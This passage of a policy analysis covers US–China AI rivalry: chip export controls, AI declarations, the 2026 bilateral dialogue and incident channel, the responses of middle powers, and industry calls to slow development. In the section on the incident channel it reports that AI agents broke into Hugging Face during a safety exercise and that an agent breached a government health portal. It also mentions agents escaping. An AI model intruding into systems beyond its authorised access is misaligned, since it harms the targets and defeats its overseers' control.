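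Governments have restricted the movement of people and money more directly. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including students in critical fields, but within three months Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 372,500 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25. The pandemic caused much of the early drop, and many families may have chosen cheaper or friendlier countries since then.

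In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement but limited it to basic research, leaving out technologies such as AI. A month later, the United States began banning American investment in certain Chinese AI systems, including any meant for military use, and requiring investors to report investments in others. Chinese start-ups can no longer count on American venture capital, which used to bring advice and contacts as well as money.

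### The reasons governments gave

A government could restrict chips because it fears China's army, wants economic dominance, is in an ordinary trade dispute or believes AGI is near. The table compares the official or reported reason for each measure with other circumstances that may help explain it.

| Measure | Stated or reported reason | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | A wish for the largest possible lead |
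| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | National security and economic strength | Officials' belief that AGI might be near |
| US investment rules, January 2025 | Military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses | A wish to slow Chinese AI in general |
| Chinese rare-earth licences, April 2025 | National security and non-proliferation | New American tariffs two days earlier |
| US licences for the H200, January 2026 | A stronger American technology industry | Nvidia's lobbying and trade bargaining with Xi |
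| Chinese limits on H200 imports, 2026 | Less dependence on American technology | Protection for Chinese chipmakers |
| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Closing a way around the chip controls | Pressure from China hawks after the midterm elections |

No government gave AGI as its formal reason for any of these measures, but some of the people behind the American ones were thinking about it. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in March 2025 that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities and that the United States had to stay ahead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said three weeks before the October 2022 controls that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He said it had previously aimed to stay only a couple of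 generations ahead.

Sullivan's speech is the clearest evidence that Washington was competing for its relative position. The breadth of the 2022 chip controls alone doesn't show whether the motive was military or economic. The rules applied to all of China, while a government worried only about particular weapons could try to keep chips from the companies that build those weapons. But the officials who wrote them would reasonably answer that the Chinese army can get chips from any Chinese company.

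US policy since 2025 looks less like the pursuit of a permanent lead. A government that expected the leader in AGI to stay ahead forever would not sell H200s to its rival as part of a trade settlement. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump defended the sale of older chips by saying that otherwise the Chinese will "make them themselves". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in the same week he suggested China might get Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This resembles the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. Kessler also expected the H200 sales to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", which implies that foreign customers are worth keeping.

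Some of these restrictions would probably have existed without AI. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, and the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, when few officials talked about AGI. The evidence therefore shows that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI and has restricted trade to do so, but it gives much less support to the first step in the argument, the belief that whoever leads in AGI will lead permanently. Buchanan and a few others came close to that belief, but the next administration has repeatedly traded away restrictions that it would have kept if it had held it.

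### Declarations and who signed them

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement supporting open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments, while Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

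A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined China and more than eighty other countries in calling for secure and trustworthy AI. But that same month, at a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries present supported. The United States also voted against appointing a scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

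None of the declarations was binding, so signing one committed a government to little. Refusals are more informative, because refusing draws criticism and gains a government little. The United States and China both stayed out of the agreement most relevant to a war between them. China has been more willing than the United States to sign declarations on civilian AI.

China has also proposed its own institutions. In July 2025, three days after the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai. The plan called for shared infrastructure, open-source models and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Like Xi's later speeches, the plan suits China's position, because China is behind in chips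 and wants others to use its models.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not arrange a second round. The next talks took place in September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, describes the 2026 talks as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Bessent wanted to discuss shared risks from open and closed models, according to the Chinese 凤凰网 report *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026).

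Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement calls it AI.

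The channel could give each government a way to explain that an AI incident was not a deliberate attack. In July 2026 hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If agents did this to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche observes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

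Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the reports. The published agreement settles none of this, and it does not define an incident or name the people at each end.

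A warning can also reveal secrets, because a government that explained how its AI agents had escaped would disclose what they can do and how its companies test them. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information, the same difficulty Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to involve humans in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he described it accurately, the new understanding is much broader than a similar agreement Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which applied only to nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains it.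 China's account of the meeting refers only to keeping AI under human control and doesn't mention military limits, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on volny.centrum.cz. The article also asks whether one officer's approval of a whole operation would count, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

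On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, again without giving details. This was a change from September, when he wrote before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The exchange due by November was scheduled for the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from earlier that month. It is unclear whether the officials met as planned, and neither government appears to have announced a result. In a speech covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he hoped to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Such a comparison would be more useful than another general statement, because it could help the two sides form the shared assessment of danger that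 Abraham and colleagues think restraint requires.

The dialogue suggests that rivalry does not always destroy cooperation. Talks about AI became more frequent in 2026, even as both countries tightened their control over chips. But neither government has yet agreed to anything that would slow its companies or reveal what they know. The two have cooperated where the race gave them little reason not to. An incident channel, for example, is useful to a country whether it is ahead or behind, and it hardly changes the gap between them.

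Experts disagree about whether a secure lead would help cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States and China may not be able to achieve much more than they did in September, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump feels free to talk partly because he is confident in the American lead. Both can be right if the leader relaxes as the gap grows while the follower becomes more suspicious. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

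### How other large economies have responded

Restrictions written mainly for China have also affected other countries. Under the rule of 16 November, a Malaysian data centre company needs a licence for advanced American chips, but an American company operating in Malaysia does not. The rule may be about security, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. This gives other governments a reason to build their own capacity, though most would still have to buy the chips from Nvidia.

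The Netherlands has the most leverage because of ASML's monopoly. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let the company ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones. It told parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan introduced similar controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. Without the Dutch and Japanese controls, China could have bought much of what the United States refused to sell it.

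Despite the Dutch export controls, China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up on machines that the rules still allowed. Restrictions imposed in stages can speed up the purchases they are meant to prevent, because buyers expect the next stage.

The European Union is trying to build its own AI infrastructure while aligning itself with the United States. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for very large AI data centres. In August, as part of a tariff settlement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to match American security standards to keep technology from leaking to rivals. The purchases would give Europe more computing capacity but make it more dependent on the United States.

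In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed first, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed within about ten weeks. These nine countries and the United States produce roughly 40 percent of world output at market exchange rates. They would still need the European Union to reach the majority that Davidson's argument requires. The declaration does not commit anyone to sell a particular product or to stop trading with China, so it is far from an agreement to share AGI.

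Some Gulf states have gained access to advanced American chips by aligning with Washington. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese investments to satisfy American officials. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, which American companies need, so the two countries could bargain for access that most poorer countries cannot get.

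India has kept more of its options open. It signed both Pax Silica and the Paris statement that the United States rejected, and its government subsidises computing for Indian start-ups. Britain has stayed closer to the United States but plans to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

The middle powers have mostly adapted to the division and tried to profit from it, and have done little to overcome it. Few have used their control of key inputs to make the United States or China cooperate. The Dutch could in theory make sales to American chipmakers' suppliers conditional on an AI safety agreement, but they depend on the United States for defence, and ASML uses American parts.

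### The calls to slow down

The strongest counter-evidence of 2026 came from the AI companies themselves. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

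The companies' promises fit a game in which each player holds back as long as the others do. Giving outside evaluators access requires little of a company and is easy for its rivals to see, so Anthropic could go first. Anthropic could lose customers and its place at the frontier if it slowed down alone, and no company committed to doing that.

The American government refused to slow the companies down, and Trump openly gave competition with China as a reason. China's foreign ministry also rejected the companies' calls and warned them against spreading panic, 凤凰网 reports. China's refusal was not simply a response to America's. Trump said that leaving AI alone was "China's position also".

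If both governments mean what they say, they are not yet in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that see little danger in speed would not prefer mutual restraint to racing, so they would continue even if they trusted each other completely. But we cannot tell from their public statements whether they are hiding doubts, since a government that admitted to wanting a slowdown would weaken its position in any negotiation over one.

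Chinese experts explained more fully why they opposed a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, after Amodei and Altman published new pieces on 30 November urging caution. DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake set the pace. The chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, accepted that AI had already begun to improve itself but preferred continuous monitoring of models to a slowdown.

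These arguments concern the value of development and the motives of American executives, and none depends on China winning. The experts also favoured working with the United States on safety. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with common safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. Triolo thinks each country needs compulsory reporting before the incident channel can work, so people who reject a slowdown could still help to build that channel.

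American policy may change too. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Many in Congress also want tighter controls on China's access to chips. If Congress adopted both policies, it would be asking China to join a slowdown while cutting off the chips it would need to catch up if the slowdown failed.
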